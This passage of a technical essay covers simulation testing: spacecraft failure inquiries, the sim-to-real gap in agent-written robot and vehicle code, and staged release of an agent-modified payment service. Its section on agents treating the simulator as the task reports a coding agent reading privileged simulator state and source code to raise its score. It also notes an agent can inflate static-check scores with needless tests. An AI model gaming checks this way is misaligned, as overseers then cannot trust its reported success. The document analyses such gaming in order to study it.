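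A test before the flight should have caught this. But the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings, so the testers used an emulator, which had the wrong map. During the flight, engineers repeated the test with the real controller, found the fault and sent corrected software about three hours before landing. Without the correction, the service module could have struck the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield.

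Running the same emulator for longer would not have helped here. A more detailed emulator would have helped only if its makers had known about the missing map. Waiting for the real controller would have taken time, but nobody would have had to guess what was wrong.

*CST-100 Update* (2020), a NASA release, lists 80 recommendations from the independent review, 21 of them on testing and simulation. One is to run an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. For the next flight, Boeing simulated the mission from 26 hours before launch through docking and landing, according to Space War's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation*.

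Even end-to-end tests have to simulate some parts of the system. *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (Sloss, 2020) reports that NASA's safety advisers found a similar weakness in its Moon programme. The teams for the rocket, the spacecraft and the ground systems each tested their own computers against emulators of the others. NASA replied that its laboratories already did integrated testing. Sloss points out that even a laboratory with all the flight computers would need to simulate the engines and other machinery.

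### Schiaparelli and the upside-down estimate

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016, its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung more violently than its engineers had expected. For a moment it turned faster than its inertial unit could measure, a condition called saturation, and the unit raised a warning flag.

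According to the published inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), while the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The radar measured a distance *r* to the ground, and the software calculated the altitude *h* from it. In simplified form,

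*h* = *r* cos *θ*

where *θ* is the estimated angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The lander was hanging nearly straight, so the true angle was close to zero and *h* should have been close to *r*. But the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so at a height of 3.7 km the software would have calculated about −3.6 km.

The software detected that its measurements disagreed, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway because landing required it. It then acted as if the lander had already reached the ground. It released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

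The engineers had relied on a simulator of the whole descent, which they ran many times with random variations. Its parachute model left out area oscillations, the rapid changes in how widely a canopy opens at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that these oscillations alone could explain the violent swinging. The engineers also believed the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it, and it actually lasted far longer. A separate test bench had an inertial unit like the lander's but could not feed it realistic motion, so the engineers used the bench only for electrical and polarity checks.

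A more detailed parachute model would have revealed part of the problem. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own model after the crash, the rotation exceeded the unit's limit in a significant number of runs. But Tolker-Nielsen thinks Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, the lander would turn only about 2 degrees in that time. So a simulator with a perfect parachute model and a 15-millisecond flag would probably have shown safe landings. The engineers had made two separate mistakes, and correcting one would not have exposed the other unless seeing the saturation had prompted someone to measure how long the flag lasted.

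More random runs would not have helped, because every run used the same parachute model. Even a real test could have missed the problem. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but the parachute would have been tested below the speed of sound, and the violent behaviour appears only at higher speeds.

Deliberately saturating the real unit and measuring how long the flag lasted could have exposed the problem. The engineers would have had to suspect that saturation might happen, but they wouldn't have needed to know why. Their simulations had shown that rotation above 150 degrees per second was possible, but they considered the margin below the unit's limit sufficient.

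Tolker-Nielsen recommends two measures that don't require an accurate theory of parachutes. The first is to simulate an oscillating force, variable in size and direction, on the parachute line. The second is to have the software check that its calculated altitude is never negative.

### Assumptions shared by the code and the simulator

In these cases, the same assumption often shaped both the code and the tests. Ariane 5's trajectory was missing from the inertial unit's specification, so the supplier didn't design or test the unit for it. Starliner's software and the emulator both lacked the correct thruster map, probably because their makers worked from the same documents. Schiaparelli's engineers didn't expect saturation, so they didn't design the software to cope with it or test what would happen.

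Schiaparelli's flight software also had a sign error in how it handled saturated readings. A subcontractor had copied the mistake from a mathematical model of the guidance program. It did not contribute to the crash, because the lander would have lost track of its orientation whichever way its orientation error built up. But comparing the software with the model would not have revealed the mistake, because both contained it.

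Let *A* be an assumption built into the simulator, such as the 15-millisecond flag. The code meets the same simulated flag whether or not *A* is true of the real unit, so

P(pass | *A* is true) = P(pass | *A* is false)

By Bayes' theorem, a pass then leaves the probability of *A* unchanged. An engineer who was 90% sure of the 15 milliseconds before a million successful runs should still be 90% sure afterwards.

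Catching such failures requires checks from outside the simulator. Lions recommends identifying the code's unstated assumptions about its equipment and having people outside the project review them. Tolker-Nielsen similarly suggests asking NASA to check the parachute model for ESA's next Mars lander. NASA is a good choice because it had flight experience with such parachutes.

### Adding failures to the simulator afterwards

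Defenders of simulation can reply that it lets engineers remove the kinds of fault they already know about, and that they can add each new failure to the simulator once it has happened. The cases here support both points. After the Ariane accident, engineers ran the inertial software with the trajectory from the actual flight and reproduced the failure. *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (ESA, 2016) reports that ESA did the same for the lander's control system. Engineers found Starliner's thruster fault in a laboratory test in time to correct it, and the repeat flight docked with the station in May 2022. Much of Schiaparelli's descent also went as predicted, and it came down near the centre of the expected landing area.

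Engineers can reliably reproduce a failure only once they understand its cause. Both of Starliner's uncrewed flights had thruster failures. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* quotes NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, as saying that earlier investigations "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause". Propulsion problems then extended Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, from a planned 8 to 14 days to 93, and NASA brought the capsule home without its crew.

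Engineers also have to decide how broad a lesson to draw. A new scenario with the clock set 11 hours wrong would catch the same clock error, while Boeing's full-length simulation could catch other mistakes at the boundaries between segments. But broad lessons can be hard to apply. Lions recommended complete simulations with as much real equipment as technically feasible, yet 20 years later Schiaparelli's engineers again had to simulate a flight without the real inertial unit.

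### When an agent writes the code

None of these inquiries involved coding agents, so applying their findings to agents is an inference. Wrong parameters and situations that nobody simulates seem likely to become bigger problems when agents write the software.

An engineer who has worked with a real service may notice when a simulated one is unrealistic, as NASA's parachute experts could. An agent that has worked only with the simulator has less reason to doubt it. For example, StrongDM's twins have no usage limits, so an agent working only with a twin might write code that sends hundreds of requests a second, which the live service could refuse. The agent's training may have covered such limits, but models don't always apply what they have learned, as the defence missing from the DNS resolvers showed.

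Teams are more likely to miss a situation when the software changes quickly. A team chooses scenarios with a particular design in mind, but an agent may change that design several times a day. If it adds a cache to speed up the payment service, the team needs new scenarios in which the cached results are out of date. An agent may also reuse code that worked well in another project, as Ariane 5's engineers did, even though the assumptions that made it safe there no longer hold. If nobody reads the code, the team may not realise that its scenarios need to change.

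Agents make twins easy to build, so teams could also start replacing more real components with models. But a payment team can usually compare its twin with the live service far more easily than Ariane's engineers could test an inertial unit in a simulated flight.

Testing parts separately may become less of a problem for online services. Boeing split up its tests because a full run took more than a day, but a simulator with its own clock can often run a whole service through a day of events in much less time. The problem could return if several agents each build one part and test it against their own models of the other parts.

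## Agent-written code in robots and vehicles, simulated and real

Several studies from 2026 ran agent-written programs both in a simulator and on real robots. They give the most direct evidence so far of how often a program that passes in simulation also passes on a real robot. This comparison is harder to make for robots and vehicles than for payment software. A payment team can compare its simulated twin with the live service for less than a hundred dollars, while physical trials take time, need someone to reset the scene and can break things.

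### Software in the loop and hardware in the loop

Suppose an agent has written a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. A simulator calculates the positions of both cars and what the sensors would report. The code reads those reports and sets the throttle and brake, the simulator moves the cars accordingly, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this software-in-the-loop testing when the code runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the control unit that will go into the car, and the simulator sends it signals through the connections the real sensors would use.

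Hardware-in-the-loop testing needs more equipment and can't run faster than real time, but it can expose code that is too slow. If the code takes 100 milliseconds longer on the car's own computer, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 3 metres before it reacts. A software-only simulator can pause until the code finishes, so the delay has no effect in the simulation unless engineers add it. Real hardware can also reveal faults that don't appear in an emulator, as Starliner's thruster controller did.

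Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, describe software-in-the-loop testing of model-written driving functions as a quick preliminary check. Their workflow first examines the order of events in the code, then runs the code in a simulator or on a car's control unit. In one of their examples, a car has only a camera, but its braking code waits for a lidar (a laser sensor) to detect a pedestrian. The code would pass in a simulator that supplied lidar readings, but the real car would probably not stop.

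### Where the simulator and the world differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how code behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. In robots and vehicles it has several common sources:

| Source | What a simulator may assume | What can happen in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera sees every object clearly | Glare hides the car ahead |
| Calibration | The camera points exactly where the software expects | An error of one degree moves a grasp 17 mm off target at a distance of one metre |
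| Friction | The road is dry | With half the grip, a car needs twice the distance to brake |
| Contact | Objects are rigid and touch cleanly | A gripper slides off something soft or round |
| Delay | Commands take effect at once | A finger lags behind its command and closes too late |

### A cruise control written by a small model

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had a language model write an adaptive cruise control in C++. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was small enough to run on their own computer, because carmakers often can't send confidential data to an outside company. The process had seven steps:

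1. The engineers wrote a specification based on ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control.
2. The model wrote a function that takes the position and distance of the car ahead and the motion of its own car, and returns throttle and brake commands.
3. A program checked that the function was in the right place and that the code compiled.
4. Another tool looked for memory errors and violations of MISRA, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software.
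5. Unit tests compared the function's outputs with the required ones. The process withheld the details of each failure from the model so that it could not fit the code to individual tests.
6. Code that passed became part of a complete driving system in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The system had to detect the car ahead in simulated camera images, while a separate monitor with access to the exact positions judged the drive.
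7. After a failure, the model received feedback and tried again.

Across three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass all the checks before simulation: 2 each for structure and compilation, 4.3 for the coding rules and 8 for the unit tests. Qwen's model was small even by 2025 standards, so a current one would presumably need fewer.

In CARLA, the car ahead behaved randomly, which stopped the model from tailoring its function to one drive. The gap to that car, *c*, and the acceleration, *a*, had to satisfy

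*c* ≥ max(*c*_min, *τ*_min · *v*) and |*a*| < 5 m/s²

where *c*_min is the smallest allowed gap, *τ*_min is the smallest allowed gap in seconds and *v* is the car's speed. The acceleration limit did not apply to emergency braking. All three functions kept close to the chosen distance of 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and stayed within the acceleration limit.

This is good evidence that simulation can guide a weak model to working code, but narrow evidence about safety. If *τ*_min were one second, a 10-metre gap would satisfy the rule only up to 36 km/h. The functions also kept their braking below 5 m/s² in emergencies, which Kirchner and Knoll count as a success. That braking limit makes ordinary driving comfortable but could be dangerous in an emergency, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop at 5 m/s² and only 25 metres at 8 m/s².

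Kirchner and Knoll did not run the code in a car on a road and leave real-world testing to future work, so their study can't show how large the sim-to-real gap is.

### The same programs on four robots

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure the gap. The researchers demonstrated each of eight tasks once on xTrainer, a two-armed robot, while a camera recorded colour and depth. The tasks included stacking cups, opening a drawer and putting an apple in a bowl. GPT-6 Astra built models of the objects from the recording, and the researchers placed them in a physics simulator with a model of the robot. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, then wrote a control program, examined its failures in the simulator and revised it. The controller had no access to the program that scored the runs.

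The researchers froze each program after two to eight rounds of revision. They then tested it in the simulator on 50 new arrangements of the objects and on the real robot with ten arrangements. Three other robots practised in the same simulated scenes without demonstrations of their own.

| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
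| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

The humanoid ran only four of the tasks on real hardware, and both its figures refer to those four. Its whole-body controller shifts its base whenever it moves its arms, and the programs did not correct for this. The researchers had fixed its lower body in place in the simulator, so no arrangement of objects could have exposed the problem there. Ariane 5's flight simulations similarly left out the component that failed.

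For the other robots, the simulated and real totals are close, but results on some tasks differ. xTrainer's tower-building program succeeded in all 50 simulated arrangements but failed in two of ten real ones. ARX LIFT2 did better in reality than in simulation on the drawer task (9 successes in 10, against 70%) and worse at lifting a box (6 in 10, against 80%). Ten trials are too few to be sure about any single task, but totals can look alike partly because the simulator makes some tasks too easy and others too hard.

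### What an agreement rate is worth

A simulator and a robot can have similar success rates but fail on different runs. To check for this, Sun and colleagues worked out each object's starting position from the first camera image of each real trial, recreated that arrangement in the simulator and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of the 80 trials on xTrainer and in 90% on ARX LIFT2.

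The simulator's 95% agreement rate on xTrainer is only slightly better than the 91% that would come from predicting success every time. xTrainer succeeded in 73 of its 80 trials, and the simulator was right in 76. On ARX LIFT2, predicting success every time would have been right in 61 trials, while the simulator was right in 72. ARX LIFT2 therefore provides stronger evidence that the simulator can predict failures, even though its agreement rate was lower.

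One way to allow for this is to calculate what share of the blanket prediction's mistakes the simulator avoids. If *A* is the simulator's agreement rate and *B* is that of the blanket prediction, the share is

(*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*)

This gives 3/7, or 43%, for xTrainer and 11/19, or 58%, for ARX LIFT2.

A team deciding on a release needs to know something more specific, which is how often code that passes in the simulator fails in reality:

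*q* = P(real failure | simulated pass) = (simulated passes that fail in reality)/(all simulated passes)

An agreement rate mixes these failures with false alarms, in which the simulator fails a run that would have succeeded.

Sun and colleagues don't break down the disagreements by type, so their results give only a range for *q*, the share of simulated passes that failed on the robot. For xTrainer's four disagreements, *q* is zero (0 of 69) if all four were false alarms and 5.2% (4 of 77) if all four were simulated passes that failed on the robot. The same calculation for ARX LIFT2's eight disagreements gives a range from zero (0 of 53) to 11.6% (8 of 69).

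Even at the top of these ranges, a simulated pass lowered the chance of a real failure from 8.8% to 5.2% on xTrainer and from 24% to 12% on ARX LIFT2. But the samples are small. Four failures in 77 runs are compatible with a long-run failure rate of up to about 11.5%, at 95% confidence.

Some studies report only the two success rates. If *s* is the simulated success rate and *r* is the real one, and both cover the same mix of situations, then

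max(0, *s* − *r*)/*s* ≤ *q* ≤ min(*s*, 1 − *r*)/*s*

For the humanoid, *s* is 0.84 and *r* is 0.325, so *q* lies between 61% and 80%. The range is approximate because the simulated and real trials used different arrangements, but a simulated pass was clearly more likely to be followed by a real failure than by a real success. The same method of building scenes and writing programs gave a *q* of at most about 5% on one robot and at least about 61% on another, so a team can't assume that a simulator's *q* for one machine holds for others.

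### Results from other robots

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs on a Franka arm written by human experts, by a small model called Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, and by the same model after further training with rewards for success in a simulator. Each program had to lift a cube or stack one cube on another.

| Author of the programs | Lifting, simulated | Lifting, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
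|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 93% | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| Qwen | 25% | 24% | 4% | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 80% | 84% | 44% | 76% |

The simulated figures come from 100 trials each and the real ones from 25. For lifting, the two agree well. For stacking, the trained model did much better on the real robot, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The simulator apparently made stacking too hard, so a team that required 70% success in simulation would have rejected programs that succeeded 76% of the time on the robot.

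The simulator did rank the three authors correctly on both tasks, so it can be reasonable to use for choosing between versions even when its success rates are wrong. These results don't give *q*, because Fu and colleagues did not match each real trial with a simulated one.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents in the physical world, find that researchers rarely measure whether a simulated pass carries over to a robot. They give three further results:

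- ReSkill, another system that rebuilds real tasks in a simulator, produced programs that succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. If both sets used the same situations, *q* was between 14% and 25%.
- Agentic RSR's programs solved ten tasks in simulated copies of real scenes, and eight of those tasks also succeeded on the robot. That puts *q* at 20% when each task counts once, but ten tasks are compatible with anything from about 3% to 56%.
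- In robotic endoscopy, researchers tested a combination of controllers by replaying recorded data, which seemed to support it. On the physical robot it failed in all 16 attempts to insert the instrument, each of which ended in an emergency stop.

As with recorded web traffic, a replay can't show the response to a movement that the original controller never made.

In a follow-up to the endoscopy result, a coding agent received human judgements of the physical attempts and, over four generations of programs, raised the number of successful insertions from 2 to 17 out of 21. The four remaining failures would still be serious in a patient.

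### When the agent treats the simulator as the task

In Push-T, a common robotics exercise, a robot uses a single point of contact to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) gave the task to Claude Code with Anthropic's model Fable 5. The agent found a two-dimensional simulator online, ran experiments to learn how the block moves and wrote a controller that succeeded in all 200 test runs. A neural network trained on 200 human demonstrations succeeded in 62.5%.

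The agent's controller read the block's exact position from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. After the researchers noticed this, they asked for a version that used camera images, and success fell slightly, to 97.2%. When they extended the task to all 26 letters, the agent also read the simulator's source code to find out why it was failing on difficult shapes. That was a sensible way to improve its score, but the agent was learning how pushing works in the simulator, which may differ from how it works on a real table.

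Xie and colleagues warn that coding agents typically treat the simulator they receive as a complete and authoritative specification of the task. An agent may therefore rely on data, contact behaviour or numerical quirks that don't exist on a physical robot. They recommend treating a simulator as an uncertain hypothesis. All of their own results are simulated, including those with two models of robot arms, so the warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

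An experiment in *RESET* supports it. Sun and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into their simulated scenes, had the agent practise there and then tested its programs in the correct scene. In one case they set the table 2 centimetres too low. The agent's initial program for stacking cups happened to release each cup at the right height for the low table and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. Three separate attempts produced programs that succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time in the correct scene, compared with 96% after practice in that scene.

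Most of the other errors did less harm to learning. After practicing in scenes where objects were up to 20% too large or the table was too low, the agent still wrote programs that succeeded at least 98% of the time on two tasks. In these cases it had learned to write code that measures the scene, which can tolerate some error in the simulator. For instance, the code set the height of a grasp from the observed rim of a cup instead of using a fixed number.

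The errors were more harmful to testing. Programs that worked well in the correct scene failed at least half the time in 12 of 18 scenes with enlarged objects, and in 3 of 6 with a low table. So a slightly inaccurate simulator may be good enough for an agent to learn in but still give a misleading success rate.

### Checking the simulator against a known success

Engineers can run a simple test of a simulator by sending the commands recorded in a successful real run to the simulated robot and checking whether it also succeeds. Sun and colleagues replayed each demonstration this way without attaching the object to the gripper, so the simulated fingers had to hold it by contact alone. They also compared the objects' outlines in the real and simulated images.

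The two checks flagged 13 of the 16 size or position errors that made a working program fail, including every one where the table was too low. The three they missed were in scenes with enlarged objects. When the researchers tripled the objects' mass, the checks didn't flag the change because the recorded movement still worked. One successful movement isn't enough to determine an object's mass if it would also have succeeded with many other masses.

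The usual remedy for unknown quantities such as mass and friction is to vary them during practice. In one task, the robot passes a mug from hand to hand and puts it in a box. A program that had practised with a single assumed mass succeeded only 10% of the time when the mug was three times as heavy. After practice with several combinations of mass and friction, it succeeded every time. The method did not help with a drawer three times as heavy as assumed, which the robot never opened.

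### Correcting the simulator from failed trials

A failed trial gives different information, because it can show where the simulator is wrong. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, used this to adapt agent-written robot code with only five real trials per task. The agent first practised in a rough simulator. It then went through the following cycle:

1. The robot runs the current program once.
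2. The agent runs the same program in the simulator. If the simulated result differs from the real one in a way that matters, it changes the simulator until it reproduces what happened.
3. The agent proposes several explanations for any weakness and writes a possible repair for each.
4. It tries all the repairs in the corrected simulator.
5. It chooses one, or keeps the current code, for the next real trial.

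The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task, with a person resetting the scene after each. The researchers then froze the code and ran ten new trials on each of three tasks: moving plates into a box, folding a towel, and scanning and packing two objects. The code succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials. A comparison method that transferred code from the simulator without any real trials succeeded in 2 of 30.

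This is strong evidence that a few physical trials can make simulation much more useful. It doesn't show how accurate the corrected simulator was, because the agent also changed the code. Another comparison, which used a second simulator in place of the robot, helps separate the effects. On the scanning tasks, agents that tested their repairs in simulation reached 85% success, compared with 58% for agents that repaired the code directly after each trial.

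*PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026) corrected a simulator in finer detail for a robot with two arms and two hands, each with 22 joints. The agent-written programs detect contact partly by delay, because a finger that touches an object falls behind its command. If a simulated finger has the wrong delay, the program may detect a touch that never happened or miss a real one.

They recorded each real joint as it followed a set of movements. They then chose its friction and inertia in the simulator, written together as *θ*, to make the average of

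(*q*_sim(*t*; *θ*) − *q*_real(*t*))²

as small as possible, where *q*_sim and *q*_real are the simulated and real joint angles at time *t*. They also gave the simulated hand the real controller's settings and limits. On new movements that they had not used for fitting, the typical error fell from between 0.80 and 3.1 degrees to between 0.12 and 0.18 degrees. The new movements serve the same purpose here as held-out scenarios do for code.

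Ruan and colleagues then corrected the simulator after each round of runs on the robot, changing details such as the height of the table and the softness of contacts. One program, which played "Ode to Joy" on a piano, succeeded in all 32 simulated test layouts. After one update to the simulator, it succeeded in none. The agent revised the program, and the new version succeeded in 31.

The 32 clean runs did not show how close the program was to failing, because they all used the same assumptions about the piano and the hand. When engineers correct a simulator, they therefore need to rerun everything that passed in the old version.

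The real robot played the piano, stacked cubes and wrote with a brush, but Ruan and colleagues measured reliability only in simulation and did not report success rates over repeated real trials. Their joint measurements are good evidence that the simulated hand moves like the real one in free motion, but weaker evidence about contact, because the researchers did not calibrate contact stiffness.

### Two simulators of the same machine

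Testing code in a second simulator can expose some of these problems without a physical trial. Hu and colleagues had their agent practise in one simulator, MuJoCo, and tested its code in another, Isaac Sim, which uses different physics, images and system settings. On the scanning tasks, the code's success rate in Isaac Sim was near zero at first but rose sharply after a single trial and one repair. This suggests that the agent had learned useful methods but had tied them to details of MuJoCo.

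Even the same simulator can produce different results after someone corrects it. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven robot benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One success check counted a bottle that had fallen off a table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's score on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, and the method moved from last place to first.

Driving simulators also differ in how they draw camera images, model tyres and time their sensors. Kirchner and Knoll tested their cruise controls only in CARLA, and running the same three functions in a second simulator would take little extra work. If a function kept its distance in one and hit the car ahead in the other, at least one simulator would be wrong, and engineers could look for the cause before anyone drove the car. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the simulators were right, because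 both might model the road as dry or leave out the delay in the brakes.

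## From simulated passes to a release decision

Online services have an advantage over robots and rockets, because a team can expose new code to real use a little at a time and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

### One change on its way to customers

Suppose the agent fixes the power-cut fault in the payment service by making the service save both keys to disk before it instructs the card processor. The service handles a million payments a day.

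| Step | What the team learns | Possible harm | What stops or reverses the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the repair survives power cuts and retries at moments the tester chooses | None to customers | A broken invariant |
| Shadow running | How the new version handles real requests, and how much time and memory it needs | A leak of copied customer data, or real charges if someone leaves the processor connected | A difference from the old version that nobody can explain |
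| Release to 1% of customers | How the live processor responds to the new version's instructions | Wrong charges among 10,000 payments a day | Any double charge, or an unusual number of failed payments |
| Full release | How the service copes with full load and very rare situations | Wrong charges among a million payments a day | The same alarms, if the old version can still take over |

Shadow running tests the scenarios as well as the code. If one order in 500 arrives twice with different keys, the team learns before the new version charges anyone that its assumption about retries is false. Shadow running can also reveal resource use that the simulation didn't measure, such as the excess memory that Datadog found in redis-rust. But customers made the copied retries in response to the old service, so the copied traffic doesn't include the extra retries that a slower new version would cause.

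When 1% of customers have the new code, a day without failures supplies 10,000 successful real payments. By the rule of three, the team can then be 95% confident that full release would cause at most about 300 failures a day. Ten thousand successful simulated runs give the same bound, but only for failures that the simulator can produce, while real payments also cover harm that it misses. The bound from real payments assumes that the team chose the customers at random and would notice every double charge. Customers may not complain until they read their bank statements, so someone has to compare the processor's records with the orders each day.

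One day is often too short. If the new version charges twice in one payment out of 10,000, it will cause about 100 double charges a day after full release. The chance that it gets through a day at 1% without any is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%

After three days the chance falls to 5%. A fault that occurs once in a million payments would take an average of 100 days to appear at 1%, so customers will probably encounter it only after full release.

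Some alarms need a threshold. If 1% of payments normally fail because of expired cards and similar problems, the team should expect about 100 failures among 10,000 daily payments, give or take 10. An alarm at 130 would go off by chance only once in several hundred days.

Switching back to the old version can charge a customer twice. Suppose the new version crashes after instructing the processor, the team switches back, and the customer's app retries. The old version finds no record of a finished payment and doesn't look for the saved processor key, so it sends a second instruction with a new key. The same thing can happen during the partial release if the retry reaches a machine that still runs the old version. To prevent this, the team can keep each order on one version and let the new version finish its open orders before switching it off. The team should also simulate the switch in both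 directions, since TigerBeetle's fuzzers missed three upgrade bugs because they never tested a change of version.

### Changes that a team cannot take back

Gradual release protects customers when any harm appears quickly, stays within the small group that gets the change first, and stops after a rollback. Many changes don't meet those conditions.

Data migrations are a common example. Suppose the agent shortens the stored idempotency keys to save space and deletes the originals. Two different keys can now look the same, so the service mistakes some new orders for repeats and never charges for them. Restoring the old code doesn't restore the old keys. If all customers share one table, the migration affects everyone on the first day, even if only 1% use the new code. The team can rehearse the migration on a copy of the real data, store both forms of each key for a while and delete the originals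 much later, so that only the final deletion is irreversible. Sion and April list data migrations among the areas that assurance methods still need to cover.

Some failures may also appear only after the trial ends. A fault in how the service handles keys older than 24 hours won't show up on the first day, and one in monthly billing may take a month to appear. Other failures can affect customers outside the trial group. If the new version sends too many requests, the processor may block the company's whole account, which would disrupt service for the 99% of customers on the old version too.

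A small release gives little reassurance about security, because attackers don't behave like a random sample of customers. If StrongDM's software wrongly let a former employee into a folder, the employee would have no reason to report it, and reverting the change would not undo the disclosure. Some systems can't be released gradually at all. An Ariane 5 launch, for example, commits the whole rocket. In both cases, more of the evidence has to come before release.

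### Reading, running and proving

Before release, a team can also read the code or prove things about it. The three methods miss different faults:

| Fault in the payment service | Human review | Simulation | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping requests both lead to a charge | A careful reader may notice | Found if a run produces the right order | Found if the proof covers threads |
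| The code charges twice only at the processor's real web address | Easy to see if someone reads that line | Missed if every run uses the twin's address | Found if the proof covers the actual code and any address |
| The processor forgets keys after 24 hours, but the team thinks it keeps them forever | Found if the reader knows the processor's rules | Missed if the twin also keeps them forever | Missed if the model also keeps them forever |
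| The specification ties keys to login sessions, so a retry after a new login charges again | A reader may question it | Missed if the oracle follows the specification | Missed if the specification is the thing proved |

A proof has a precise limit. Let *M* be the set of all executions that the proof's model allows, and *G* the set of executions in which no customer pays twice. The proof establishes that

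*M* ⊆ *G*

The proof covers every execution in *M*, including those that ten million seeds might miss. Let *E* be the set of executions that can happen in production. To conclude that production is safe, the team also needs *E* ⊆ *M*, which the proof can't establish. If the processor loses keys and the model doesn't include that event, then *E* contains executions outside *M*, and the customer can pay twice even if the proof is correct. The simulator can also omit production events, and it covers only a sample of the executions it can generate. But it usually runs the production code, whereas many proofs concern a simplified design.

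Sion and April would accept a proof in place of tests for a single critical guarantee if the code is suited to proof. This seems sensible for the small part of the payment service that decides whether a key is new.

Proofs used to take specialists months. Keles and colleagues say that review used to scale best and formal verification worst, but that agents have reversed this order because they can write specifications and run proofs as they work. They estimate that making invariants explicit still takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code, but each invariant can also be used to check later versions. For example, when an agent sped up redis-rust but broke its single-server consistency, the existing linearizability test caught the mistake.

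### Checks that developers start themselves

Static checks, which search a program's text for suspicious patterns without running it, are faster than all three methods. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant with such checks at AUMOVIO, a supplier of automotive technology. The assistant had three tools, for generating code, editing it and verifying it against coding rules. The agent could call the verification tool, and developers could also run it at any time on any code. The researchers wanted developers to have this access because a model is badly placed to judge whether code it has just written needs a closer look.

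Nine developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. In a survey afterwards, verification received 4 of the 10 votes for most-used tool, and generation and editing received 3 each. A one-vote lead is too small to mean much. More interestingly, developers also ran the checks on human-written code. Only one of the nine said the generated code always followed the rules.

The results also show that static scores can mislead. On one set of rules for C, the company's production code broke 2.45 rules per function, while the best generated code broke 1.22. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the generated code was better. The checks reward a function for testing each input itself, but human engineers often omit such a test because another part of the program already guarantees that the input is valid. An agent can therefore improve its score by adding needless tests, which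 take up space and time on a car's small computer.

The study didn't report whether the generated code compiled or worked, and the survey answers were the developers' own estimates. So the pilot offers some support for letting people start checks independently of the agent, but no evidence about simulation. A static check of the payment service could show that the code looks up a key before each charge, but not what happens when two requests look up the same key at once.

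### A report for each requirement

Somebody has to combine these different kinds of evidence into a decision. Sion and April propose that people first approve a contract listing what the program must demonstrate and what evidence would be enough, before any code exists. The verifier later reports on each requirement separately, as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. For the repaired payment service, a report might look like this:

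| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut never leads to a second charge | Verified for a single version | 10,000 clean runs with power cuts at random moments |
| Switching versions never leads to a second charge | Violated | The new version crashed, the old one handled the retry, and the ledger shows two charges |
| Every paid order gets a confirmation | Partly verified | Clean runs for all cards except a new type that the twin doesn't support |
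| A retry after more than 24 hours never leads to a second charge | Not verified | The twin never forgets a key |

Suppose 1,000 tests cover the first three rows and 990 pass. The score is 99%, and it would be the same if the ten failures were spelling mistakes in the confirmations. The fourth requirement has no tests, so it doesn't affect the score. Someone who reads the table can block the release because of the second row and ask for a better twin because of the fourth.

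Sion and April leave out an overall score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number. Their report would also give the strength of the evidence, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests caught. They suggest requiring stronger evidence where the risk is greater, for example more for a rule about who may read a document than for a tool that formats text. Questions the specification leaves open stay in the contract as open questions, so the agent can't settle them silently.

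Sion and April have not tested whether the proposed reports lead to better decisions than ordinary test results do. Their experiment produced no such reports, and they say a study with users would be needed to find out. Readers may also miss results at the end of a long table.

### Incidents as new scenarios

However good the report, some faults will reach customers. Suppose one of them pays twice because the app restarted and made a new key. The team can turn this incident into a scenario:

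1. Collect the logs and work out the order of events.
2. Run those events in the simulator against the version that failed.
3. If the simulator doesn't show the double charge, correct the simulator first.
4. Repair the code and run the same events again.
5. Vary the details, for example by restarting the app at other moments or switching to a second phone.
6. Correct the operational profile if restarts turn out to be more common than the team thought.

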